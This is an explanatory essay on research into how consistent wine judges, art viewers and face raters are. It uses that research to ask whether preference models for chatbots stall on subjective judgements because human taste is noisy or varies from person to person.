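# What research on connoisseurs says about the limits of learning taste

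## What does it mean for a model to learn taste?

A preference model is a language model that has learned to score answers roughly as people would. Developers show people two answers to the same question, record which one each person picks, and adjust the model until its scores match the picks. They then use the scores to train chatbots, so a chatbot may also fail to learn whatever the preference model missed about good writing.

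Bigger models with more training data tend to do better, and preference models partly follow that pattern. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million recorded preferences. Scaling up made the models better at catching flawed answers and, at the larger sizes, at recognising correct ones. It brought no similar gain in predicting subjective preferences, such as which of two replies somebody likes more.

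That result may mean that the models are missing something that people with good judgement can perceive. It may also mean that there isn't much to learn, because people disagree with each other about what is good, or with themselves from one day to the next. We can't tell which from a model's score alone. It helps to measure how consistent people's judgements are, and researchers have done that for experts in wine, art and music, mostly without AI in mind.

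### Why connoisseurs?

A connoisseur is someone with deep knowledge of an art, a food or a drink and a practised ability to judge it. Some of the questions connoisseurs are asked have right answers, such as who painted an unsigned picture or whether a young wine will age well. But there is no right answer to which wine deserves a gold medal at a fair, and this kind of judgement resembles the subjective tests on which preference models stop improving.

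If an anonymous visitor to a website contradicts herself about two chatbot replies, carelessness is the obvious explanation. It is a much weaker explanation for a wine judge. Connoisseurs have trained for the job, care about it and often earn their living from it, so if shared and stable taste exists anywhere, it ought to show up in them. (The comparison isn't perfect. A judge with thirty glasses on the table is probably not at their best.)

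Some wine judges have also faced blind tests. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, used flights of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. The California State Fair once made would-be judges take a qualifying exam. According to Pucilowski (2019), in *Pooch Pucilowski Observations on Wine Judging*, the exam tested whether people could repeat their own judgments, not whether they were good judges, which may not even be possible to establish. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013) likewise defines an expert as someone who gives similar scores to identical wines.

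That premise is useful because researchers can check it without knowing a wine's true quality. But it is easy to satisfy, because a judge who gave every wine a silver medal would satisfy it perfectly, even though those medals wouldn't help anyone tell the wines apart.

### Two judges, three wines

Suppose two judges, Ana and Ben, score three wines out of 20. A week later they score the same wines again, without knowing they have tasted them before.

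| | Riesling | Merlot | Syrah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, first tasting | 18 | 11 | 13 |
| Ana, second tasting | 16 | 13 | 13 |
| Ben, first tasting | 16 | 19 | 13 |
| Ben, second tasting | 18 | 17 | 13 |

The Riesling's four scores average 17, the Merlot's 15 and the Syrah's 13. These differences are *shared taste*, the stable part of the verdicts that the judges have in common. Ben also gives higher scores than Ana overall, averaging 16 to her 14, but that difference doesn't show which wine is better.

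The Merlot averages 15. Ben is a point more generous than the average judge, so we would expect him to give it about 16, but he averages 18 over two tastings. We would expect Ana to give it 14, but she averages 12. At both tastings, Ben likes the Merlot more than the shared ranking would suggest, and Ana likes it less. This is *private taste*, the stable part of a judge's verdicts that is specific to that judge.

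The remaining component is *occasion noise*, the part of a verdict that changes when the same person judges the same item again. Ben gave the same Merlot 19 and then 17, one point either side of his average for it. His first score of 19 therefore breaks down into 15 for the Merlot's average, 1 for his generosity, 2 for his private taste and 1 for the occasion.

Without the second tasting, Ben's 19 would look like three points of private taste, and nobody could tell that one of those points would be gone a week later. For this reason, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate abstract paintings and faces, then rate them again after a week. With that many ratings, researchers can estimate how much of the total variance comes from each part. Our example of three wines and two judges only illustrates the idea, since some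 noise always remains in the averages. Leder and colleagues also computed their results with and without the judges' general generosity, because it could reflect how someone uses a scale or how much they enjoy things.

The term "occasion noise" comes from *Noise*, a book by Sibony, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They also count stable differences between judges as noise, which they call "pattern noise". That makes sense in a courtroom, since a prison sentence shouldn't depend on who hears the case. It makes less sense for wine, because Ana isn't making a mistake when she dislikes a Merlot.

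### Agreeing with yourself and agreeing with others

*Retest reliability* is how closely one judge's second verdict on an item matches the first, when the judge doesn't know that the item is a repeat. *Consensus* is how closely different judges' verdicts on the same items match. Researchers often express both as correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation at all. Write S, P and O for the variance that comes from shared taste, private taste and occasion noise. If the three are independent and the judges are equally noisy, then:

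retest reliability = (S + P) / (S + P + O)

consensus = S / (S + P + O)

Private taste raises judges' agreement with themselves but not with each other, while occasion noise, the variation in a judge's ratings from one occasion to the next, lowers both. So judges can't be expected to agree with each other more than they agree with themselves. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) therefore treat retest reliability as an upper bound on consensus.

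Both figures can be misleading. In an example from a UC Davis summary of a study of wine assessors, a judge's scores all shift by two points the second time. The correlation is perfect, but the judge is hardly consistent, so the study also measured the gap between the two scores and how often both fell in the same quality category. The problem is worse for consensus. Many papers report Cronbach's alpha, but Kramer and colleagues warn that this statistic rises with the number of judges even when their agreement stays fixed. If any two judges correlate at only 0.2, fifty of them together still produce an alpha of about 0.93. An alpha that high means that the average of the fifty judges' scores is dependable, even though the individual judges agree only weakly.

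These measures let us distinguish two complaints about taste that people often confuse. A target gives a *thin signal* when shared taste accounts for a small part of the variation in verdicts, and an *inconsistent signal* when occasion noise accounts for a large part of it.

Suppose Ana always gives 17, 12 and 13, and Ben always gives 17, 18 and 13. Both are perfectly reliable, but their scores correlate at only 0.14, so the signal is consistent but thin. Now suppose they have no private tastes, but their scores vary so much between repeats that each judge's second set correlates with the first at 0.14. By the formulas above, consensus is again 0.14. This signal is both inconsistent and thin, because most of the variation in the scores is noise rather than shared taste.

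Measuring only consensus can't distinguish these cases, but they need different remedies. If the disagreement comes from noise, averaging many tastings will recover what Ana and Ben think. If it comes from private taste, more tastings by the same two people won't resolve it, but knowing who gave each verdict will help.

### How a preference model learns

Preference models mostly learn from comparisons, not from scores out of 20. A *preference pair* consists of two items or answers and a label that records which one a judge preferred. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. The labels may come from paid annotators, from chatbot users who choose between two replies, or from votes. Wang and colleagues took pairs of answers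 from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and labeled the one with more net upvotes as preferred.

To turn such labels into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the two answers have scores *a* and *b*, then:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The chance that a judge picks A over B depends only on A's score minus B's. The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, 73 per cent if A leads by one point and 95 per cent if A leads by three.

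Lambert describes the training in *Lecture 2* of the same course. Developers give a language model a final layer that outputs a single number. The model scores both answers in a pair, the formula converts the difference into a probability, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the judge's actual pick more probable. Many papers call the result a reward model.

Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A judge's generosity also cancels out, because Ben's extra point applies to both wines he compares. Private taste and occasion noise still affect the labels. Comparing the Riesling and the Merlot from the table, Ana picks the Riesling twice, while Ben picks the Merlot and then the Riesling. Three of the four labels favour the Riesling, so the best fit gives it a 75 per cent chance of being picked, or a lead of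 about 1.1 points. The labels don't record that Ana and Ben have different tastes, or that Ben changed his mind. A standard preference model gives each answer one score, whoever is judging, so both kinds of disagreement appear in its data only as contradictory labels.

Researchers then test the model on pairs that were not in its training data. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of these pairs on which the model picks the same item as the judge, and guessing gives 50 per cent. *Test loss* also takes account of confidence. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's pick, averaged over the test pairs, so lower is better. A model that gives each item in every pair a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 0.69. The loss on a single pair is 0.11 if the model gave the judge's pick a 90 per cent chance, and 2.30 if it gave 10 per cent.

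Two models can have the same accuracy but different losses, especially on matters of taste. Suppose that judges split 60 to 40 on every pair in a test. A model that gives the majority's choice a probability of 60 per cent has an accuracy of 60 per cent and a loss of 0.67. A model that gives the same choice 90 per cent has the same accuracy, but its loss is 0.98, much worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each option 50 per cent. A high loss on subjective pairs may therefore reflect bad taste or just overconfidence.

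A *scaling trend* is a steady gain in a score, or a steady fall in test loss, as models or training data grow. Wang and colleagues tracked test loss and found no such trend on subjective preferences.

### Four explanations

Several things could keep a preference model from improving on subjective pairs as it grows, and more than one may apply at once.

People may have real and steady preferences that differ from one another's, which would weaken the signal. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that some people like short replies and others long ones, and that two people can disagree about which reply is more useful. A model that gives each answer a single score can't suit both people, however large the model is. If preferences do differ in this way, each judge should make mostly the same choices when asked again, different judges should often disagree, and a model should improve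 once it has information about who is judging.

Or the signal may be inconsistent. Lambert notes that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on context and framing, which is a difficulty for a method that collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly. If the signal is inconsistent, judges should fail to match their own earlier verdicts, and knowing who is judging should help much less.

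Either kind of signal lowers the *noise ceiling*, the best score any predictor could reach against a given set of verdicts. An accuracy of 65 per cent is poor if the ceiling is 90 but close to the best possible if the ceiling is 66. If the ceiling is well above what models achieve, the shortfall must come from the model or its training data.

When one kind of model beats another on the same verdicts, it is natural to suspect a limit in the weaker model. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a test made of pairs of creative and other subjective writing, matched for grammar, factual accuracy and length. Standard preference models reached 52.7 per cent accuracy, barely better than guessing, while models that reason in text before they judge were about 30 per cent more accurate. The verdicts must therefore contain patterns that the standard models missed, so noise can't explain all of their failure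 on that test. But the two kinds of model differ in design, so the result doesn't show whether size alone would have helped.

The last possible explanation is a mismatch between the preferences a model is trained on and those it is tested on. Wang and colleagues trained on StackExchange votes, then tested on choices by chatbot users, ratings by expert annotators and labels from GPT-4. They suspect a mismatch in style, because their larger models relied less on length, while some of the tests favoured longer answers. *LitBench* (2025), a paper on judging stories, reports that training on the target kind of preference mattered more than the number of parameters. If a mismatch is the cause, a model that stalls on the test should keep improving on new pairs from its training source, and some further training on the target group's preferences should improve its test results again.

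## How consistent are expert wine judges?

Much of what we know about whether wine judges give the same wine the same rating twice comes from one competition, the California State Fair. Its chief judge started the testing. For about a decade, its advisory board then let Robert Hodgson, a professor who had taught oceanography, analyse and publish the results, even though they reflected poorly on wine competitions.

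### Three glasses from one bottle

Hodgson's 2008 study covers 2005 to 2008, with 65 to 70 judges a year working in panels of four. In each 30-glass flight (a batch of wines for one sitting), four wines appeared three times. All three glasses of each wine came from the same bottle, so a bad cork can't explain why a judge scored them differently.

About 10 per cent of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within one medal band. Another 10 per cent gave the same wine a Bronze on one tasting and a Gold on another, or varied even more. A typical judge's scores for one wine varied by about four points either way on a scale from 80 to 100. A judge's three scores for the same wine matched exactly about 18 per cent of the time.

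Fairly small variation in a judge's ratings is enough to produce those figures. The finer version of the fair's scale has ten grades, from No Award through Bronze minus, Bronze and Bronze plus up to Gold plus, so each medal covers three grades. *A maximum entropy estimate of uncertainty about a wine rating* (Bodington, 2023) reports that the ratings one judge gives the same wine within a flight have a standard deviation of about 1.3 grades on average. If a judge's ratings of a wine follow a bell curve with that spread, centred on the middle of the Silver band, each rating has about a 75 per cent chance of being some kind of Silver. The chance that all three ratings are Silver is only about 42 per cent, and the chance that this happens for four such wines is about 3 per cent. A judge can therefore usually be within a grade of their own average and still give the same wine different medals.

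Bodington (2017), in *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates*, examined four tastings that included hidden repeats. About a third of judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two thirds came within two ranks. They were probably more consistent than chance alone would explain, though the result depends on the judges, the tasting procedure and how much the repeated wine differs from the others in the tasting.

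Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they rejected than about wines they liked. A fault such as vinegar is presumably easier to recognise a second time than a degree of excellence. But the scale exaggerates the difference, because it has only one grade for wines a judge dislikes, No Award, and nine for wines a judge likes. With that caveat, the pattern resembles Wang and colleagues' finding that larger preference models did better on flaws but not on subjective preferences.

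Hodgson found almost no relation between judges' consistency in one year and their consistency in the next (a correlation of −0.01). This does not show that all judges are equally inconsistent, because each year's measure of a judge rests on only a dozen glasses, and some judges will look consistent by chance. *The latent distribution of a rating observed* (2022) examined blind triplicates from 72 judges at a commercial competition and found that the judges' ratings did not all follow the same distribution. Some judges may well be more consistent than others, but one year's results are a poor way to identify them.

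When a judge scores the same wine several times within a flight, the scores can also vary for reasons other than a change of mind. By the third pouring, the judge's palate is more tired, the previous wine may have left a taste behind, and the bottle has been open longer. These effects count as occasion noise, but the noise within a flight may differ from the noise in verdicts given a week apart in a quiet room.

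### Did quality play no part in half the panels?

Hodgson's most quoted conclusion is that only about half of the judging panels gave awards based solely on wine quality. He ran an analysis of variance for every panel, which compares the differences between wines' average scores with how much the scores vary when judges score the same wine again.

Because of the word "solely", a panel doesn't fit that description if its members reliably differ in how generously they score or in personal taste, even if they all also respond to the wines. Ana and Ben wouldn't fit it, although both consistently preferred the Riesling to the Syrah.

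In other panels the test may have found no significant difference between the wines. That is weak evidence that quality played no part, because each panel had only four repeated wines, and four wines may happen to be about equally good. Suppose shared taste makes up a third of the variation in scores, private taste a sixth and occasion noise half, which is close to the average across wine studies. With four judges, four randomly chosen wines and three tastings of each, a standard test at the 5 per cent level would miss the differences between the wines in about one panel in six, even though shared taste affected the scores in every panel. If the test also allowed for other judges having different private tastes, it would miss the differences in nearly half of the panels.

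A statistically significant result shows that a panel reliably scored some wines higher than others, but it doesn't show that those wines were better.

### What one rating is worth

Outside experiments like Hodgson's, competitions rarely give a judge the same wine twice, so they usually have one rating from each judge for each wine. Bodington proposes a way to estimate how uncertain such a rating is. His estimate is a compromise between the observed ratings and a uniform distribution, which represents total ignorance because every grade is equally likely. If a judge has rated a wine *n* times, the uniform distribution gets a weight of 1/(1 + *n*), which is a half for one rating and a quarter for three.

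On a ten-grade scale, the simplest form of this approach would give the observed grade a probability of 55 per cent and each of the other nine grades 5 per cent. Bodington finds that "not very credible", because a judge who gives a Gold minus is more likely to give a Silver plus next time than a Bronze. So he also assumes that ratings cluster around a centre. He tried the method on blind triplicates from a tasting in Stellenbosch, South Africa, and its error was less than a quarter of the error from treating the observed ratings as exact.

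The exact weights are a modelling choice, and another statistician might pick different ones. The difficulty they address applies equally to preference pairs with a single label.

### Wine judges and other professionals

The State Fair could be unusual, so it helps to look at more than one competition. In *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, Ashton (2012) reviewed studies of how closely judges agreed with themselves or with one another, and compared them with research on six other professions. Wine judges had a mean retest correlation of 0.50 and a mean consensus of 0.34. In the other professions, mean retest correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.91, and mean consensus from 0.37 to 0.75.

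Wine judges do worse than other professions on both consensus and retest reliability, but the gap is much clearer on retest reliability. Their agreement with each other is only slightly below the lowest figure for any other profession, while their agreement with their own earlier judgments is 0.20 below.

If we put Ashton's averages into the formulas for retest reliability and consensus, occasion noise accounts for 50 per cent of the variation in scores, shared taste for 34 per cent and private taste for 16 per cent. On these figures, wine verdicts are a fairly weak signal, mainly because they are inconsistent. Without the noise, about two thirds of the remaining variation would be shared, so more tastings would improve the signal more than knowing who the judge was.

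This breakdown is rough because the averages come from studies with different judges, wines and scales. The comparison with other professions is even rougher. Doctors see patients who range from healthy to gravely ill, while competitions mostly receive wines that their makers thought worth entering. This narrower range of quality lowers correlations even if wine judges are as precise as doctors.

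Ashton's averages include a larger and more encouraging study, *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008). It used scores that 571 people gave over 15 years on an advanced course at the Australian Wine Research Institute. Three quarters of them were winemakers, and the rest were traders, researchers and journalists. They scored wines out of 20 for overall quality, weighing the aspects of quality however they liked. They knew their judging was being assessed, but not which wines in the large flights were duplicates.

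Two thirds of the tasters had a statistically significant correlation between their first and second scores for red wines, but only half did for whites. Tasters without a significant correlation weren't necessarily scoring at random, especially with few wines to compare. When the scores were grouped into quality categories, agreement between the first and second ranged from moderate to very high. Most tasters also gave clearly different scores to different wines, so their consistency didn't come merely from giving every wine the same mark.

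Gawel and Godden suggest that the tasters may have scored red wines more consistently by using colour as a cue, since deep colour in a red tends to go with stronger flavour and other qualities that people value. If they are right, part of the tasters' consistency came from seeing the wine. Colour does carry information about a wine, but relying on it would make judges look consistent even when it misleads them.

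Combining the scores of three tasters made the verdicts on red wines more consistent, but the benefit for whites was less clear. In a study by Lawless and colleagues that Ashton includes, the retest correlation was 0.53 for individual judges and 0.90 for the average score of six judges. Averaging partly cancels out judges' errors when those errors are independent.

### How much do judges agree with each other?

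Pucilowski, the State Fair's chief judge, warns that a silver medal doesn't mean every judge gave the wine a silver. He is most surprised that one judge can give a gold to a wine that another gives no award.

Scores from the fair only partly support him. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington 2023) plots the correlations between pairs of judges who rated the same wines there in 2019. Most are between 0.3 and 0.7, which is much better agreement than Ashton's average of 0.34. But some of the agreement may have causes other than taste. The judges write their ratings on a form that lists the grape, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar, so two judges who both distrust sweet wines could agree without tasting anything. They also discuss each wine after a first rating and then rate it again, which would inflate any correlations computed from the second ratings.

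In *Rate the Raters* (2021), Bodington used the fair's data on 54 judges and 2,811 wines to measure how well the other judges' ratings jointly predicted each judge's own. Most judges had a strong positive multiple correlation with the others, but about 10 per cent gave ratings that were indistinguishable from random assignments.

A multiple correlation measures how closely a judge agrees with colleagues, not how consistent the judge is, so this result doesn't prove that one judge in ten is guessing. A judge with unusual but perfectly consistent taste could get the same low correlation as one who scored wines at random. A competition that wants its awards to reflect shared taste may have reason to exclude both, but a model that learns one person's preferences could predict the consistent judge's scores very well.

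There is some evidence that wine critics disagree partly because their tastes differ. *The preferences and prejudices of Australian wine critics* compares four critics who had all scored the same 258 wines. The mean correlation between pairs of critics was 0.435, and Cronbach's alpha for all four was 0.748. The paper then uses regression models to explain the gap between each critic's score and the average of the other three. Purely random variation between tastings would leave the models nothing to explain, but they identified specific preferences. Part of the disagreement is therefore private taste, or at least a stable habit of scoring some kinds of wine higher than colleagues do.

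Tasters showed a similar level of agreement at the most famous blind tasting, which the wine merchant Steven Spurrier organised in Paris in 1976. Nine French judges scored Californian and French wines out of 20, and Californian wines came first among both the whites and the reds. Spurrier and a fellow organiser, Patricia Gallagher, also scored the wines, though their scores did not count. On the white wines, 21 of the 55 possible pairs of these eleven tasters had a correlation above 0.5, and only four had a negative one. Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement on rank order that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.43 for these wines, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of a little under 0.4 between two tasters.

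So the judges agreed to some extent, but not completely. Chateau Montelena from California had the highest total among the whites, yet the judges agreed about it less than about almost any other white wine. They agreed most about the runner-up, a Meursault Charmes from Burgundy. Which of the two should count as the winner depends on whether you think a competition should reward the highest total or the broadest approval.

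The Paris tasting can't show how much of the disagreement was noise, because no judge scored the same wine twice under different numbers. The scores also weren't entirely independent. Bodington cites George Taber, who wrote a book on the event, as saying that people discussed the wines during the tasting. The judges scored one wine at a time, and the organisers have never disclosed the order.

### The same wine at different competitions

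Wine competitions don't agree with each other very well, which suggests that averaging several judges doesn't make a panel dependable. In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, Hodgson (2009) followed more than 4,000 wines through 13 competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47 per cent won at least one gold medal, but 84 per cent of those gold-medal wines won no award in at least one other competition.

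That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the more competitions a wine enters, the more chances it has to win nothing at one of them. If a good wine had only a 30 per cent chance of winning nothing at each of five other competitions, 83 per cent of such wines would win nothing at least once. Judges could therefore agree reasonably well and still produce a figure like Hodgson's.

Hodgson's other test is harder to explain away. If winning gold at one competition doesn't make a wine more likely to win gold at the next, the number of golds per wine should follow the pattern expected by chance, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. Hodgson found that it did, and concluded that luck greatly influences which wines win gold. Ashton reports a mean correlation of 0.11 between the competitions' results, so judges at different competitions may share a little taste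 across all awards, not just golds.

The organiser of the Los Angeles County Fair's contest called the findings "hogwash", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*. Hodgson offered the newspaper two possible explanations, that the judges are unreliable or that the wineries are sending different samples to different competitions.

Noise in judges' scores can't fully explain the low correlation. If two judges typically correlate at 0.34, the average scores of two separate panels of four should correlate at about 0.67, far above the observed 0.11. Medals are coarser than scores, which lowers the correlation somewhat, but other factors must be lowering it too.

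Judges on the same panel may agree partly because they taste under the same conditions. They drink from the same bottle, usually at the same temperature, and often after the same preceding wine. Anything that pushes all their scores in the same direction will look like shared taste within that panel and disappear when the wine is judged at another competition. If so, agreement within a panel overstates how well its verdict predicts results elsewhere. The same would be true of any group of judges who see items in the same order and under the same instructions.

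Competitions also follow different rules, so even judges who agreed perfectly could give the same wine different medals. *Quality Certification under Uncertainty* (De Nicolò and Dubois, 2025) compares five of the largest international events. A score of 90 earns a gold at Mundus Vini in Germany but a silver at the International Wine Challenge in London. Two of the five give medals to 30 per cent of entries, while the International Wine & Spirit Competition gives them to 83 per cent. The Decanter World Wine Awards tell juries the price band of the wines, and some competitions have senior judges taste the medal candidates again.

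De Nicolò and Dubois propose a common system to reduce this variation. It first rescales each judge's scores so that all judges have the same average and spread. It then groups wines into classes that differ by more than the judges' disagreement can explain, so that a wine with 89 points doesn't miss a medal given to a wine with 90 when the two scores are statistically indistinguishable. The method reduced the variance in scores when applied to data from the 2022 Citadelles du Vin competition.

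Rescaling can lower the variance of scores without making them more informative about the wines. It removes differences in judges' generosity, but each judge's ranking still reflects personal taste and variation from one occasion to the next. It also gives every jury the same average, so if one jury happened to receive the best wines, those wines would be marked down relative to the others. Competitions that follow the rules of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine take a blunter approach and drop any score more than seven points from the panel's average, which removes sincere disagreement as well as some mistakes.

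### Can competitions pick better judges?

Training and testing have evidently left a good deal of noise in judges' scores. The State Fair has tried both, and the University of California, Davis, has run a class and a test for people who want to judge at the fair. But the average spread of 1.3 grades comes from judges who had already been trained and tested.

Hodgson and the statistician Jing Cao tried to set a proper standard in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*. Their test counts a judge's scores for identical wines as similar if they fall within a set number of adjacent awards, and a smaller number makes the test stricter. For each definition of "similar", they calculated how likely a judge would be to pass by luck, which matters because a very loose definition would let almost anyone pass.

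Few judges at a major competition passed a test of their consistency. Many who failed had vast professional experience in the wine industry, which led Hodgson and Cao to doubt their starting premise that experts can give consistent evaluations under competition conditions. A narrower conclusion is that making or selling wine may require skills that have little to do with scoring dozens of anonymous glasses in a row. A winemaker, for example, can taste the same barrel many times before making a decision.

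If a judge's consistency in one year hardly predicts their consistency in the next, selecting judges by a single test will mostly favour those who were lucky that day. A competition would need to include hidden repeats in its flights for years to tell consistent judges from lucky ones. Bodington describes a programme to monitor judges whose ratings look random. This gathers evidence over time, but it measures their agreement with other judges rather than their own consistency.

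Adding judges seems safer than looking for better ones. The average of six ordinary judges' scores already reaches a retest correlation that hardly any individual could be expected to match, and a competition can hire six judges without first working out which of them are good.

### What else affects a blind verdict

Researchers can identify causes for some of what looks like noise in the ratings, and Bodington's review collects many of them. In an experiment by Ashton, judges rated New Jersey wines higher when they believed the wines came from California, and Californian wines lower when they believed they came from New Jersey. Several studies found that the order of tasting affects ratings. In one, by Mantonakis and colleagues, people who knew a lot about wine were more prone than novices to favour the first and last wines in a series. In another study, lighting colour and music changed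 the ratings of more than 3,000 novice tasters.

In 8,400 ratings given under rules that set medals at 80, 85 and 90 points, scores clustered just below those thresholds. Some judges seem to decide on the medal first and then choose a score to match, so a one-point difference can reflect a deliberate decision to deny a wine the next medal if it falls at a threshold, but mean almost nothing elsewhere on the scale.

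The effect of these influences on consistency depends on whether they vary. If a wine appears early in one flight and late in the next, order effects will lower retest reliability. If every judge sees the same flattering label every time, the label will raise both retest reliability and consensus, and the agreement will look like shared taste. A model given the label could then predict the verdicts well without learning anything about wine.

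In the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *The Color of Odors* (2001), Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu asked 54 oenology students at the University of Bordeaux to list words for the smells of a white and a red wine. In a later session, the students received two glasses of the white, one dyed red with an odourless colouring. For each word, they had to say which glass had more of that smell. They tended to use the red-wine words for the dyed glass, although the two wines smelled the same.

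This experiment is good evidence that colour can influence how trained people describe a wine. Morrot and colleagues suggest that the illusion arises when people put smells into words. The experiment is often retold as showing that experts can't tell red wine from white, but the participants were students rather than seasoned judges, and nobody asked them whether a wine was red or white. The procedure also forced them to find a difference between two wines that were identical except for colour. They didn't score the wines for quality, so the experiment can't show how much colour would affect the medals a wine wins.

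Tasters are even more tempted to rely on price, which blind tasting hides. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed more than 6,000 ratings from blind tastings in the United States. About 500 people rated 523 wines, costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle, as bad, okay, good or great. On average, they enjoyed the more expensive wines very slightly less.

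Tasters with wine training showed signs of liking the more expensive wines better. If the ratings were converted to a 100-point scale, trained tasters would give a wine that cost ten times as much about seven more points, and the others would give it about four fewer. The result for trained tasters is the less certain of the two, because they were a small minority of the sample, and four broad ratings are a crude measure of enjoyment. Price is also a poor guide to quality, since a bottle can be expensive because it is scarce or its maker is famous.

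Still, these tasters could not see the price, so if the difference is real, something in the wine must account for it. Trained tasters may perceive merits that other people miss, or their training may have taught them to enjoy the styles that the wine trade already prices highly. In the second case, experts' shared taste would be partly a product of their education, but that would not make it less stable or harder to learn.

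## How much of taste in art is shared?

Wine judges often disagree with each other, largely because each judge is inconsistent when rating the same wine again. People are mostly consistent in their judgments of paintings, but they differ from one another. Psychologists can measure both kinds of disagreement more cleanly with paintings than competition organisers can with wine, because wine goes flat in the glass and tasting a hundred wines tires the palate. However, the judges in the painting experiments are mostly students, not connoisseurs.

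### Separating taste from noise

In 2006 the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp measured how much judgments of facial beauty depend on private taste. Leder and colleagues, who later applied his method to art, describe how it works. Every judge rates every item, then rates them all again. Researchers then split the ratings, as we did with Ana's and Ben's, into an item part (shared taste), a judge-by-item part (private taste), a judge part (generosity) and an error part (occasion noise), to find out how much each part varies.

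If two judges' ratings rise and fall together from one item to the next, only shared taste can explain it, so their covariance (a measure of how far two sets of numbers move together) estimates the variance of shared taste. One judge's first and second ratings move together because of both shared and private taste, so subtracting the covariance between judges from the covariance within a judge leaves the variance of private taste. This subtraction requires each judge to rate the items twice. Any remaining variation from item to item is noise. In practice, software estimates all of these parts at once, along with small effects of the session.

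Hönekopp summed up the result in a "beholder index", which is private taste divided by the sum of private and shared taste. The index excludes noise, so 0.7 means that 70 per cent of stable taste is private. A second version counts generosity as private taste. For women judging men's faces, the first version gave 0.37 and the second 0.53, so the choice of version can determine whether private taste outweighs shared taste.

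Dividing consensus by retest reliability gives a quick estimate of how much of stable taste is shared. When Kramer and colleagues had people rate the gender of unfamiliar faces, consensus was 0.79 and retest reliability was 0.87, so about 90 per cent of the stable variation was shared. For ratings of how dominant a face looked, the figures were 0.37 and 0.62, so about 60 per cent was shared.

### Abstract paintings and faces

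Leder and colleagues studied 95 women aged 19 to 33, mostly psychology undergraduates in Vienna, who on average answered about a third of the questions in an art quiz correctly. The women looked quickly through 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces to get a sense of the range in each set, then rated them on a seven-point scale.

If all the paintings were about equally good, people would have little to agree on, so the researchers used pilot ratings to pick paintings that varied in how much people liked them. They likewise took half of the faces from the more attractive part of a larger pool and half from the less attractive part. They also checked that the paintings were largely unknown to laypeople.

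About half the women rated the pictures by their own taste. Their ratings varied for these reasons:

| Source of variation | Abstract artworks | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Judge by item (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Judge (generosity) | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Session effects | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Error (occasion noise) | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Private taste made up 74 per cent of stable taste for the paintings but only 36 per cent for the faces. Counting generosity as private taste raises these figures to 79 and 44 per cent. If the women had rated everything only once, noise would have been counted as private taste, raising the original 74 and 36 per cent to about 81 and 50 per cent.

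The correlations show the same pattern. Different women's ratings of the paintings correlated at about 0.2 on average, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the faces. But the same woman's ratings a week apart correlated at 0.71 for the paintings, not far below the 0.80 for the faces.

The women shared some taste in abstract art. Their average rating of each painting was reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92, but it was a poor predictor of what any one of them would like.

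Leder and colleagues didn't test whether the difference between paintings and faces was statistically significant, because they knew of no suitable method for comparing the indices. The gap is large, though, and their figures for faces are close to Hönekopp's.

The other half of the women had to ignore their own taste and rate the pictures as people in general would. They knew what others liked in faces, since the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98, but for paintings the correlation was only 0.64. The instruction lowered the private share for paintings from 74 to 68 per cent, but it also raised the error from 22.6 to 31.1 per cent of the variation, while the part due to the paintings themselves grew by only two points. The women seem to have been guessing at a common standard that they didn't know or that barely existed. Asking judges to set their own taste aside may therefore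 do little to strengthen a weak shared signal.

### Steadier than wine judges, but further apart

To compare these results with wine, we have to leave out generosity, since it doesn't affect correlations. Noise then accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation in the ratings of abstract paintings, shared taste for 19 per cent and private taste for 55 per cent. In Ashton's averages for wine, noise made up half of the variation and private taste only about a sixth.

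After correcting for noise in people's ratings, only about a quarter of taste in abstract paintings is shared, compared with about two thirds for wine and faces. Asking people to rate the paintings again would therefore mostly confirm that they disagree.

I would not rely too heavily on the difference in noise. The wine judges didn't know which glasses were repeats, but people can recognise a painting, so some of their consistency may come from remembering what they said last time.

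In *How Stable Are Human Aesthetic Preferences Across the Lifespan?* (2017), Pugach, Leder and Graham tested this kind of memory directly. They had 76 people aged 3 to 99 rank sets of eight paintings or photographs, then rank them again two weeks later. Undergraduates, the most consistent group, moved each picture by about one place on average, compared with 2.6 places for random ranking. They also recognised 94 per cent of the pictures they had seen.

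The evidence is mixed on whether memory explains why people's preferences stay steady. Young children and elderly people remembered the fewest pictures in this study, and their rankings changed the most. But Pugach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with Alzheimer's disease remembered pictures much worse than healthy people of the same age, yet their preferences for many kinds of picture were about as steady. If they could repeat a ranking without remembering the pictures, something other than memory kept it stable.

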